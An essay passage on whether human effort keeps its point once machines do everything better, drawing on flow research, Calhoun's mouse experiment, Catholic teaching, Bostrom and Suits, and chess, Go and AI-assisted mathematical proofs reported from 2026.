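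Wealthy heirs are a test of whether the effort in a good life has to be necessary, since they can strive as hard as anyone without needing to earn a living. Schopenhauer described rich people who hurry from place to place, asking on arrival what amusements there are, like beggars looking for a handout. But he lived on an inheritance from his merchant father and still wrote several thick books. Charles Darwin also had family money and never held a paid post, yet he spent eight years studying barnacles.

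Suppose another heir does nothing difficult. He has good friends, dines well, potters in the garden and is sincerely satisfied with his life. Someone who believes that every good life requires effort has to say he is mistaken about his own. Perfectionists, who think that living well means developing human abilities, are willing to say this, but people who think that only enjoyment or satisfaction matters have no reason to. Psychological evidence cannot settle the disagreement, because it can show how he feels but not whether feeling that way is enough for a good life.

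### Absorption and too much free time

Difficult tasks often stop feeling like an effort. *When do we experience effort?* describes someone who reads a difficult book for a book club and at first keeps thinking how much easier it would be to watch television. Half an hour later, the book is so good that it would be hard to put down. It may be as difficult as before, but the reader no longer feels any strain. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called this absorption flow and thought it most likely when a difficult task matches a person's skill.

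Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre looked for flow in everyday life in *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989). For a week, 78 workers carried pagers that beeped at random times, and each time they wrote down what they were doing and how they felt. The researchers counted them as in flow when they rated both the challenge and their skill above their personal average for the week. By that standard, the workers were in flow about half the time at work but less than a fifth during leisure. Yet they wished they were doing something else more often at work than during leisure.

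People who fear leisure often quote this finding, but the researchers' definition of flow exaggerates the contrast, because it counts an activity as challenging only if a person rates it above their own weekly average. Suppose a worker gives half her reports at work and half at leisure, and her challenge ratings average 6 at work and 3 in her free time. Her weekly average is 4.5, so a choir practice that she rates at 4 does not count as challenging. If she loses her job and nothing else changes, her average falls to 3, and the same practice now counts. The study shows that these workers found more challenge at work than at home, but it cannot show how much they would have looked for elsewhere without a job.

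Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory helps explain why the workers could be absorbed and still want to leave. Deci and Ryan argue that people need to feel competent, to feel close to others and to act by their own choice. Hard tasks can meet the need for competence, but a boss who imposes them may frustrate the need for choice. In 1971 Deci paid some students to solve puzzles and then stopped. Afterward they played with the puzzles less during breaks than they had at the start, while students who were never paid did not lose interest. Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner reviewed 128 experiments in 1999 and confirmed that people often lose interest in an enjoyable activity after being promised a reward for it.

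If so, people who no longer need a wage might enjoy some difficult activities more than they do now. This is hard to reconcile with Clay's experiments, in which payment made people keener on effort. The results may differ partly because her team paid people for trying, whereas many of the rewards in the earlier experiments were for taking part or finishing. Neither kind of experiment lasted long enough to show how decades without a wage would affect people.

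*Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being* (2021), by Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield, analyzed a time-use survey of 21,736 Americans. Well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day, stayed level, and began to fall after about five. Because people with seven free hours differ from those with two in many other ways, the researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours to themselves every day for at least six months. Those who imagined seven hours expected to feel worse than those who imagined three and a half, mainly because they would feel unproductive. The difference largely disappeared when they imagined spending the time productively.

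However, the participants only imagined an idle half-year, and they came from a society that admires productive people. The results suggest that Americans would not enjoy seven empty hours a day, but not that they would need someone else to fill those hours for them.

### Being needed

Mill's recovery began before he read Wordsworth, with a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel. In it, a boy whose father has just died resolves to be everything to his family. The scene brought Mill to tears, and from then on he felt less hopeless. He was moved by the boy's discovery that he could take care of people who depended on him, rather than by the suffering in the scene. Jahoda's list of the latent benefits of work includes a similar one, having a part in a shared purpose.

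Being needed is different from making an effort, as caring for a baby shows. Most parents would gladly let a robot give the baby its bottle at three in the morning so they could sleep. But if the robot raised their child so well that the child never missed them, most of them would feel they had lost something far more important than the effort of night feeding, even if they had plenty of time for difficult hobbies.

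The value of being needed has limits, since good parents also try to make themselves less necessary. A mother who kept her son helpless so that he would still need her would be wronging him. A society that kept some people poor so that others could enjoy helping them would be committing the same wrong. People also don't all have to be needed to live well. A hermit may be content although nobody depends on him, even if he hopes that his prayers do some good.

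Being useful to anyone at all may not be enough either. In a 2026 experiment, *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, people valued a reward more after working for it if they received it themselves, but not if it went to another person. The researchers suggest testing whether the result would be different for a friend or relative. If it were, that would fit with parents' devotion to their children, and people who wanted to be useful would need someone close to them to help, which is harder to find than a charity to join.

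### Calhoun's mouse utopia

Critics of abundance often mention an experiment by John Calhoun, who studied animal behaviour at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In July 1968 he put four pairs of mice into an enclosure about 2.6 metres square, with unlimited food and water, no predators and nesting space for 3,840 mice. *Death Squared* (1973) reports that the mice multiplied quickly at first, reaching 620 after 315 days. Growth then slowed, and the population peaked at about 2,200 on day 560.

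Calhoun's mouse colony never ran short of food, but its social life collapsed. Males stopped defending their territories, and mothers attacked or abandoned their young. Some males, whom Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", neither fought nor mated and did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. No mouse born after day 600 survived, and the colony eventually died out.

Calhoun's mice had as much food on day 200, when they were thriving, as on day 600, so comfort alone does not explain why they died out. Their number had also changed. At the peak, more than 300 mice shared each square metre of floor, and unlike wild mice they could not leave. To test the effect of abundance separately from crowding, Calhoun would have needed a second colony with the same food and far fewer animals, which he could have kept small by moving young mice out. People who keep a few well-fed pet mice in a cage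 do not usually see them stop caring for their young.

Calhoun attributed the decline of his mouse colony to too much social contact rather than comfort. In the wild, young mice that find no place in their group move away. In the enclosure they stayed, so there were far more adults than social roles, and the constant fighting disrupted the rearing of the next generation. A defender of the usual reading, which blames comfort, could point out that the nesting boxes never filled up, but mice with enough nesting space can still meet too many other mice on the way to the food.

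Applying even that explanation to people is risky. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman put groups of people in small and large rooms for several hours and reported in *Crowding and Behavior* (1975) that density by itself did little consistent harm. Unlike the mice, people can also, for example, use contraception, close a door or start a new club when the old one is full. Calhoun's mice vividly illustrate what may happen when nobody has a place and nobody can leave, which planners of a society without jobs might usefully consider, but they are not evidence that plenty is bad for anyone.

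### Work and limits in Catholic teaching

Catholic teaching offers religious reasons to doubt a life without struggle. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) discusses human limits and work, both long-standing subjects of Church teaching. In *Laborem exercens* (1981), John Paul II wrote that work is good for people in spite of its toil and "perhaps, in a sense, because of it". He thought that people become more fully human by working, and that the value of work comes mainly from the person who does it rather than from the product. Pope Francis wrote in *Laudato si'* (2015) that giving money to the poor should only be a provisional solution, because the aim should be for them to live in dignity through work.

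On this view, a universal high income would be inadequate even if it were generous and secure. But John Paul II used "work" broadly, to include intellectual as well as manual activity. If work is valuable for what it does for the worker, it can keep that value even when a machine makes a better product. The argument therefore supports giving everyone something worthwhile to do, but it is less clear that they must be paid for it.

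Christians have also found value in human weakness. Paul wrote that God's power is made perfect in weakness, and John Paul II argued in *Salvifici doloris* (1984) that suffering exists partly to bring out love in those who meet it. His example was the Good Samaritan, who bandages a wounded man and pays for his stay at an inn. But the Samaritan's love consists in relieving the man's suffering, so it gives nobody a reason to want more suffering.

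The Bible separates work from hardship. In Genesis, God puts Adam in the garden to till it and keep it, and thorns, sweat and painful toil come only after he disobeys. The Book of Revelation promises a world without mourning or pain. Christians who accept both passages can believe that people need to work and depend on one another, but they can hardly believe that the best possible life must include pain.

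### Replies to the praise of hardship

People who praise hardship have often not suffered it themselves. When James left Chautauqua, he longed for something savage, "even though it were as bad as an Armenian massacre". Around the time of his visit, in the mid-1890s, massacres of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire killed many tens of thousands of people or more, and the survivors probably would not have shared his complaint that Chautauqua was too tame. James saw the problem himself. He called his first reaction that of a "remote spectator" and joked that, as "a professor drawing a full salary", he had a duty to explain it.

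Orwell expected the same objection. He imagined a socialist telling him that nobody who knows what hard work means wants it, and that "you've never done a day's work in your life". He granted that in one sense he did not want a simpler, harder life, since he would hate to go without his morning tea. In the same sense he did not want to drink less or pay his debts. But in another, more lasting sense he did want those things, and he thought he might want a simpler, harder life in that sense too.

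That is a fair answer for himself, but he can't speak for a miner. Many people have washed clothes both by hand and by machine, or farmed with both a hoe and a tractor, and very few go back. Writers who live in comfort may still be right that it leaves something out, because they have experienced it, but they are less reliable on whether hardship would supply what is missing.

A second reply is that tastes adapt to circumstances. James observed that people's ideals depend on the lives they lead. He told his audience that keeping out of the gutter meant nothing to them but could be the most absorbing of aims for others. People who no longer have to struggle for food could come to care as much about a garden or a piece of music as others once did about eating. Their descendants might find it odd that anyone ever thought hunger was good for the character.

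Orwell shows why this reply may be too easy. He complained that most English people had got used to tasteless imported apples and were letting better ones rot under the trees. They did not feel deprived, but he thought they had lost something. Adaptation removes a loss only if the thing had no value apart from people's desire for it. Otherwise, it just hides the loss. Hardly anyone would say hunger has such value, but many would say skill and close ties to other people do, so future generations who had given up both could be content and still be missing something.

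The best reply is that chosen effort can replace imposed effort. Darwin's study of barnacles, the marathon runners and Campbell's research on leisure all support this. Orwell's own life also supports it, contrary to his argument. When he wrote the book, he was growing vegetables and keeping hens and goats at a cottage in Hertfordshire, although he could have bought his food.

But people do not always choose the effort that would do them good. The workers with pagers were absorbed in their jobs yet wished they were elsewhere, and the students who would have enjoyed a walk mostly stayed put unless they had an excuse to go. People currently overcome that reluctance every morning because they are paid to. James worried about losing such discipline, and in *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910) he proposed conscripting young men to work in mines and on fishing boats and to wash dishes. Deci and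 Ryan's research suggests that people would get more from effort they had agreed to. A team that is one player short, or a teacher who expects them on Thursday, might get them to make that effort with less resentment.

Effort that people choose for themselves is an inferior substitute for being needed. A person can decide alone to learn the cello or climb a mountain, and a society with plenty of spare time could make that easy. But being needed requires someone else, who must lack something that the person can give and a machine cannot.

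## Whether effort keeps its point when machines do everything better

If machines did everything better than people, people would have little to offer others that a machine couldn't supply. They might also lose motivation for what they do for themselves, since someone who has worked on a problem for years may lose heart on learning that a machine could solve it overnight. The fifth premise of the utopian case is that people's pursuits would still have a point. Until recently, board games were the best test of this premise, but in 2026 mathematics became another test.

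### Shallow and deep redundancy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, famous for warning that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would live for if everything went well instead. He first considers "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work but people still have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn French. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks a leisure culture could deal with this situation by teaching people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts.

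Bostrom focuses on a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He calls this deep redundancy. Tiny robots would keep people fit while they sleep, and AI would edit new knowledge and skills directly into their brains. Someone who enjoys shopping could still look for a sofa, but an AI that knows his taste would find one he likes better. Even raising children would lose its justification if a machine did it better, because parents who did it themselves would be "slightly harming" the child, as quoted in The Independent.

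Such technologies may never exist, but human effort can gradually become less necessary. Weight-loss injections already let many people get thinner with less willpower than dieting takes. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* explains that many activities people think they value for their own sake owe much of their appeal to being useful. A man who goes to the gym can test this by asking whether he would still go if a pill had the same effect on his body. He might well stop, but still take walks with a friend.

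Bostrom is nevertheless fairly optimistic. Pleasure and the enjoyment of beauty would survive, because neither requires anyone to be useful. People could also adopt "artificial purposes", goals they take on to have something to strive for, and AI could design challenges to suit them. Other purposes would come from other people. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a better singer could not take his place. Bayesian Investor's *deep utopia* (2024), a blogger's review, reports that Bostrom spends much of the book looking for purpose in social life. The reviewer thinks Bostrom says too little about Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. If those traditions are right, losing purpose would matter much less.

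It is less clear that such lives would be meaningful. As Hammerton summarises the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to aim at the good in a way that produces value, and people whose effort is redundant produce none. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good. That may be enough for a good life, but it does not give effort a point, because people could live a life of appreciation without striving, just as an audience can love a symphony without playing a note. Hammerton also complains that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

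### Suits's utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already offered a more direct defence of unnecessary effort in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978). Its hero comes from Aesop's fable, in which the grasshopper plays all summer while the ants store food. Suits's definition of playing a game has three main parts:

- The player has a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole.
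- Rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching the goal, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in.
- The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. A driver who keeps to the speed limit for fear of a fine also obeys a rule that slows him down, but he is not playing.

Suits shortened his definition of playing a game to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, he says people would think it irrational to add such obstacles to anything except a game.

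If Suits is right, better machines cannot spoil a game. Golfers have always known they could get the ball into the hole more easily by dropping it in by hand, but the rules forbid it. The rules can also forbid using a robot that never misses a putt.

Suits then imagined a Utopia where machines meet every need and have answered every scientific question. One inhabitant, John Striver, gets bored with leisure and wants to build houses. Building is a game for him because he could have any house at once but chooses a less efficient method for the sake of building. William Seeker wants to do science, but he has to avoid looking up the answers, like someone doing a crossword. The Grasshopper concludes that life in Utopia would consist of games. He sets his ideology of play against the ants' ideology of work and regards a life of play as the ideal (Research Outreach, 2020).

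But the book ends with a worry. In a vision, the Grasshopper sees the Strivers and Seekers decide that lives spent playing games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that solved problems need solving again. They turn other people against the computers and finally ban them. Later generations believe that their work is necessary, and would feel that their lives had amounted to nothing if someone convinced them they were playing games.

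Suits never quite answers this worry. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, calls the book's conclusion about play and the good life "quixotic". Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) discusses another objection, from the philosopher Christopher Yorke, that we cannot picture the games people would play in Utopia. If so, it is hard to judge whether anyone would want to live there. A defender could point to chess or football, but few people now play either all day for decades, and Suits's Utopians would have little else to do.

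### Why difficulty might be good in itself

Thomas Hurka points out in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (2019) that Suits thought successful game players were the purest example of achievement. In "Games and the Good" (2006), an exchange with Tasioulas, Hurka himself argues that achieving something difficult is valuable because it requires a person to fit many steps into one plan. A chess player may give up a bishop to open a line for an attack on the king eight moves later. Carrying out such a plan exercises her reason, and it has value even though nobody benefits from the checkmate.

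Hurka considers games the purest achievements but not the greatest. He thinks an equally difficult success deserves more admiration if it also does great good, as medical research and political reform can.

Gwen Bradford also gives difficulty a central place in *Achievement* (2015). She measures it by how much effort a task takes, so learning to walk again after a stroke can be a great achievement, although most people walk without thinking about it. On this account, a machine's ability to do a task easily does not make the task less difficult for a person.

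Difficulty alone does not seem to make an activity worthwhile, though. Moving a heap of sand with a teaspoon takes enormous effort, but few people would call it a good way to spend a year. Hurka can reply that the task takes hardly any planning. People tend to value what they have worked for (the effort paradox), but that does not show they are right to. John Tasioulas, Hurka's opponent in the exchange, puts more weight on play than on achievement. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both. If play is valuable too, a footballer who plays very badly but enjoys it also has something to gain from Suits's Utopia.

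*In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, by the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher, argues that work is bad and that people should welcome its automation. Most Americans seem to disagree. Chan and colleagues cite a poll in which 67 per cent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. In an article for IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher draws on Suits and Hurka to argue that people could flourish in a life of games. He developed the proposal further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019).

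Yet Danaher also thinks automation can create what he calls an achievement gap. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm 2020) lists four things that make an outcome more of an achievement: how valuable it is, how far it results from the person's own actions rather than luck, how much effort it took, and how freely the person acted. Automation can reduce these even if everyone keeps a job. Engineers who design a car that robots build can still be proud of it, but people who assemble a car that software designed have achieved much less.

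Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that this claim could mean either that automation removes some achievements, which is easy to believe, or that people lose more achievements than they gain, which is much harder to show. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* also finds the claim ambiguous, though it accepts that automation may threaten meaningful work.

A utopia of games would restore most of what Danaher and Nyholm list, because players choose freely, try hard and can win by skill. But the result of a game matters only to people who care about the game.

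### Cures, stakes and the temptation to use the machine

A surgeon's mistake may kill someone, while a chess player's mistake only loses a game. Players can raise the stakes by offering prize money or joining a team that relies on them, and many people care deeply about the results of games. But players add those stakes to make the game more exciting, whereas surgeons operate to save the patient's life. Giving up that purpose would be a real loss for surgeons who love their work, but it is hardly a reason to refuse the machines, because patients would be safer if their lives did not depend on a surgeon's skill.

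Ruxandra Teslo, a writer with a background in biology, thinks technology companies misunderstand people's fears when they promise cures. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026), she argues that people fear losing control and purpose, and that curing disease would not be worth a permanent loss in the standing of most human lives. She is right that a cure does not address this fear. But suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a week, and a researcher needs ten years to find a cure that a machine would find in a week. Keeping the machine switched off so that the researcher's work still mattered would let more than half a million people die.

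A good researcher would not want that, because she wants the patients to live. The vaccinators who eradicated smallpox made their own work unnecessary and were proud of it. The researcher may still be sad not to have found the cure herself. She could go on studying the disease as a puzzle, but that would be a game in Suits's sense and, by Hurka's standards, a lesser achievement than finding the cure. The fifth premise can therefore be true only of work that people value for the activity itself as well as for its results.

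Even then, the machine remains available. Referees stop chess players from using computers in tournaments, but nobody stops a novelist who is stuck on a chapter from asking an AI to finish it. As Orwell would have expected, she may feel foolish struggling for a month over something she could have in a minute. The machine is easier to resist when other people have agreed to the same rules and would mind if she broke them. Pursuits with clubs and opponents will therefore probably survive better than solitary ones.

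### Chess and Go after the machines won

People evidently did not lose interest in chess when machines became better at it. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the best programs are now far stronger than any human, but chess has become more popular since. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many of the accounts are inactive. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* attracted many of the players.

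Chess ratings suggest why. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score about

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points a game, counting a draw as half a point. Magnus Carlsen, the best human player of recent years, has a rating of about 2,840, and the best programs have about 3,600. By this formula Carlsen would score one point in about 80 games against them. A decent club player rated 1,500 would score one point in about 2,200 games against Carlsen. The comparison is rough, because programs and people get their ratings against different opponents. But it suggests that Carlsen is closer to the machines than most players are to Carlsen. Nearly everyone who plays chess has always known that somebody else could beat them easily.

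The best players have the most to lose when machines surpass them. Lee Sedol of South Korea had won 18 world titles at the board game Go when he lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019. Danaher and Nyholm report that he saw no point in continuing because he would not be "at the top even if" he became number one. Only one person could still rank first among humans, but that rank now meant less to him.

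Most other professional Go players kept playing, and they got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues, examined 5.8 million moves made by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but after AlphaGo it improved markedly and players tried more new moves. It is less certain that Go has become more popular. In Japan, the number of players had been falling long before AlphaGo.

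Chess and Go are favourable cases for the utopians because nobody outside the games ever needed the moves, so tournament organisers can ban programs without depriving anyone of anything. Srivastava (2026) argues in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* that mathematics is different because a theorem, unlike a chess game, has content beyond itself.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians also had unusually good reasons to love their work. Henri Poincaré called mathematics a "free creative art". Boston Review describes mathematical research as a rare remaining example of unalienated labour, close to what Marx admired in composing music.

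In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. In October it released hundreds more solutions to open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and that the organisations behind Lean announced the next day that it had passed. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but its president told the BBC that the rules date from before AI and that it has not decided whether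 to pay, as reported by Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, supporters of another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, published his 940-page proof of the hypothesis, which he had worked on for 12 years without AI. *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the supporters had planned to spend another year checking it. About ninety people and their AI agents then translated it into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found it depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it proves nothing. Mathematicians would have welcomed a correct version even though the question was already settled, because people could have read it. No human has read Alpöge's 17 million lines. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," the mathematician Kevin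 Buzzard said.

The proofs have led mathematicians to say what they wanted from their work. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Baker (2026) wrote in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that many of them value the illumination of proving a theorem, and the community they share it with, more than the theorem itself. He thinks AI threatens both. His colleague Josephine Yu told him that mathematics made by AI gives her less awe and joy, and that she would not buy an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band. She is sad that her daughter may not have the space to struggle with mathematics as she did.

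Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, says that most mathematicians took up the subject because they enjoy thinking, and that they find it hard to keep struggling with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. But he says they are no more competing with AI than a driver is competing with a car over speed.

AI affects these motives differently. Mathematicians who wanted to be first to settle a famous question have lost most of their chance. Those who only wanted to know the answer get it sooner. People who love thinking can go on doing it, if they can resist asking AI for the answer. Those who want to understand why a theorem is true may find AI very helpful, and Baker says he already does.

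Wanting an answer and wanting to understand the problem used to coincide, because nobody could get the answer without someone who understood the problem. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) makes a similar point about the goals of mathematics. Solving hard problems used to also produce new techniques, trained students and better textbooks, so mathematicians could reward whoever solved a problem first and trust that these other benefits would follow. Tao now wants them to give less credit for being first and more for explaining and checking. He also thinks they should regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

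Tao has another reason to regret some AI proofs. In a comment that Baker quotes, he says that mathematicians mostly pose problems in pure mathematics because trying to solve them develops the field, so it can do harm if AI alone solves one too early. Curing a disease is different, because the patient gains nothing from the doctor's struggle. The harm to mathematics would be smaller if AI also supplied the ideas that people would have discovered on the way.

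De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof has to give people insight. But that is mainly a dispute about whether to call Alpöge's result a proof, since the computer checks leave no serious doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Within ten days of the announcement, people had begun putting the result into forms they could understand. McBurnett describes a version of the proof in about 300,000 lines, an interactive map of it and a 265-page explanation. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. They evidently still wanted to understand a theorem that a machine had helped to prove.

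Explaining may not remain a human job, since Claude and two other AI systems wrote the 265 pages under the direction of the mathematician Michael Rubinstein. But a machine cannot understand the proof for a reader. Srivastava writes that understanding "has to be rebuilt in each mind", so a student who works through an old proof is not wasting time. If the need to understand things for oneself is what survives, the effort of learning keeps more of its point than the effort of contributing. Researchers who were used to adding to human knowledge have lost a good deal, far more than students and amateurs.

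Some mathematicians would prefer to keep machines out of their field. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) discusses the mathematician Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", under which departments would reserve some posts for people who avoid AI. The proposal resembles the ban in the Grasshopper's vision, but its supporters would not have to deceive themselves. A university could openly pay people to do mathematics unaided, as cities pay for orchestras although recordings are cheap. But *Math after AI* points out that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics cannot ignore what AI discovers.

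Most of these responses come from established mathematicians writing within weeks of the events. The view that mathematics was always about understanding is convenient for them, because machines had just beaten them at proving theorems. Baker admits that his search for the good in these events may be a coping mechanism. Younger people have more at stake. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that many of them wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that hiring committees will stop valuing work that machines do easily. These worries are about earning a living as well as about purpose. A secure income would remove the first worry and might make it easier to study mathematics for its own sake.

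### What nobody can do for someone else

Understanding is one of several goods that people cannot get by having somebody else do the work. Keeping a promise and being a friend are others, though for different reasons.

A person who wants to understand why there are infinitely many primes has to understand it herself, however many experts and machines already do. At present that takes effort. But if AI could edit the knowledge into her brain, as Bostrom imagines, she would understand it herself without having done anything to get there. So even though nobody can understand it for her, she may not always have to strive for it.

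Whether a machine can keep a promise for someone depends on what they promised. If a man promises to repay $100, his bank can do it for him. But if he promises to visit a friend in hospital, sending a robot does not keep that promise, even if the robot is better company. Similarly, a person has not apologised if an AI writes and sends the apology without them ever reading it.

Machines could take over many of the things friends do for each other, such as moving furniture or giving tax advice. A person who cared only about the advice would happily switch to a better adviser, which would show that there was not much of a friendship. But a friend's time, loyalty and honesty have to come from that friend, and giving them can be very hard, for example when someone is depressed for a year and refuses every invitation. No machine can take over that effort, and it is not a game, because the friend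 is not choosing a harder way to do something a machine could do more easily.

Suits's account of Utopia overlooks work whose value depends on who does it. Suppose John Striver builds a house because his daughter wants one that her father built. No computer can give her that, so building it himself is the only method. The house need not be better than one a computer would build, just as parents who treasure their child's drawing do not mind that a machine draws better. Some difficult work would therefore not be a game, even in Utopia.

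However, this depends on the daughter. She might prefer a house whose roof does not leak. She might also pretend to want her father's house to give him something to do, and he could be hurt if he found out.

Purposes that depend on other people are also very unevenly spread. A retired woman with four grandchildren and a choir may have more people wanting her time than she can manage. A man whose only regular company is at work could lose nearly everyone who would notice his absence if a machine replaced him.
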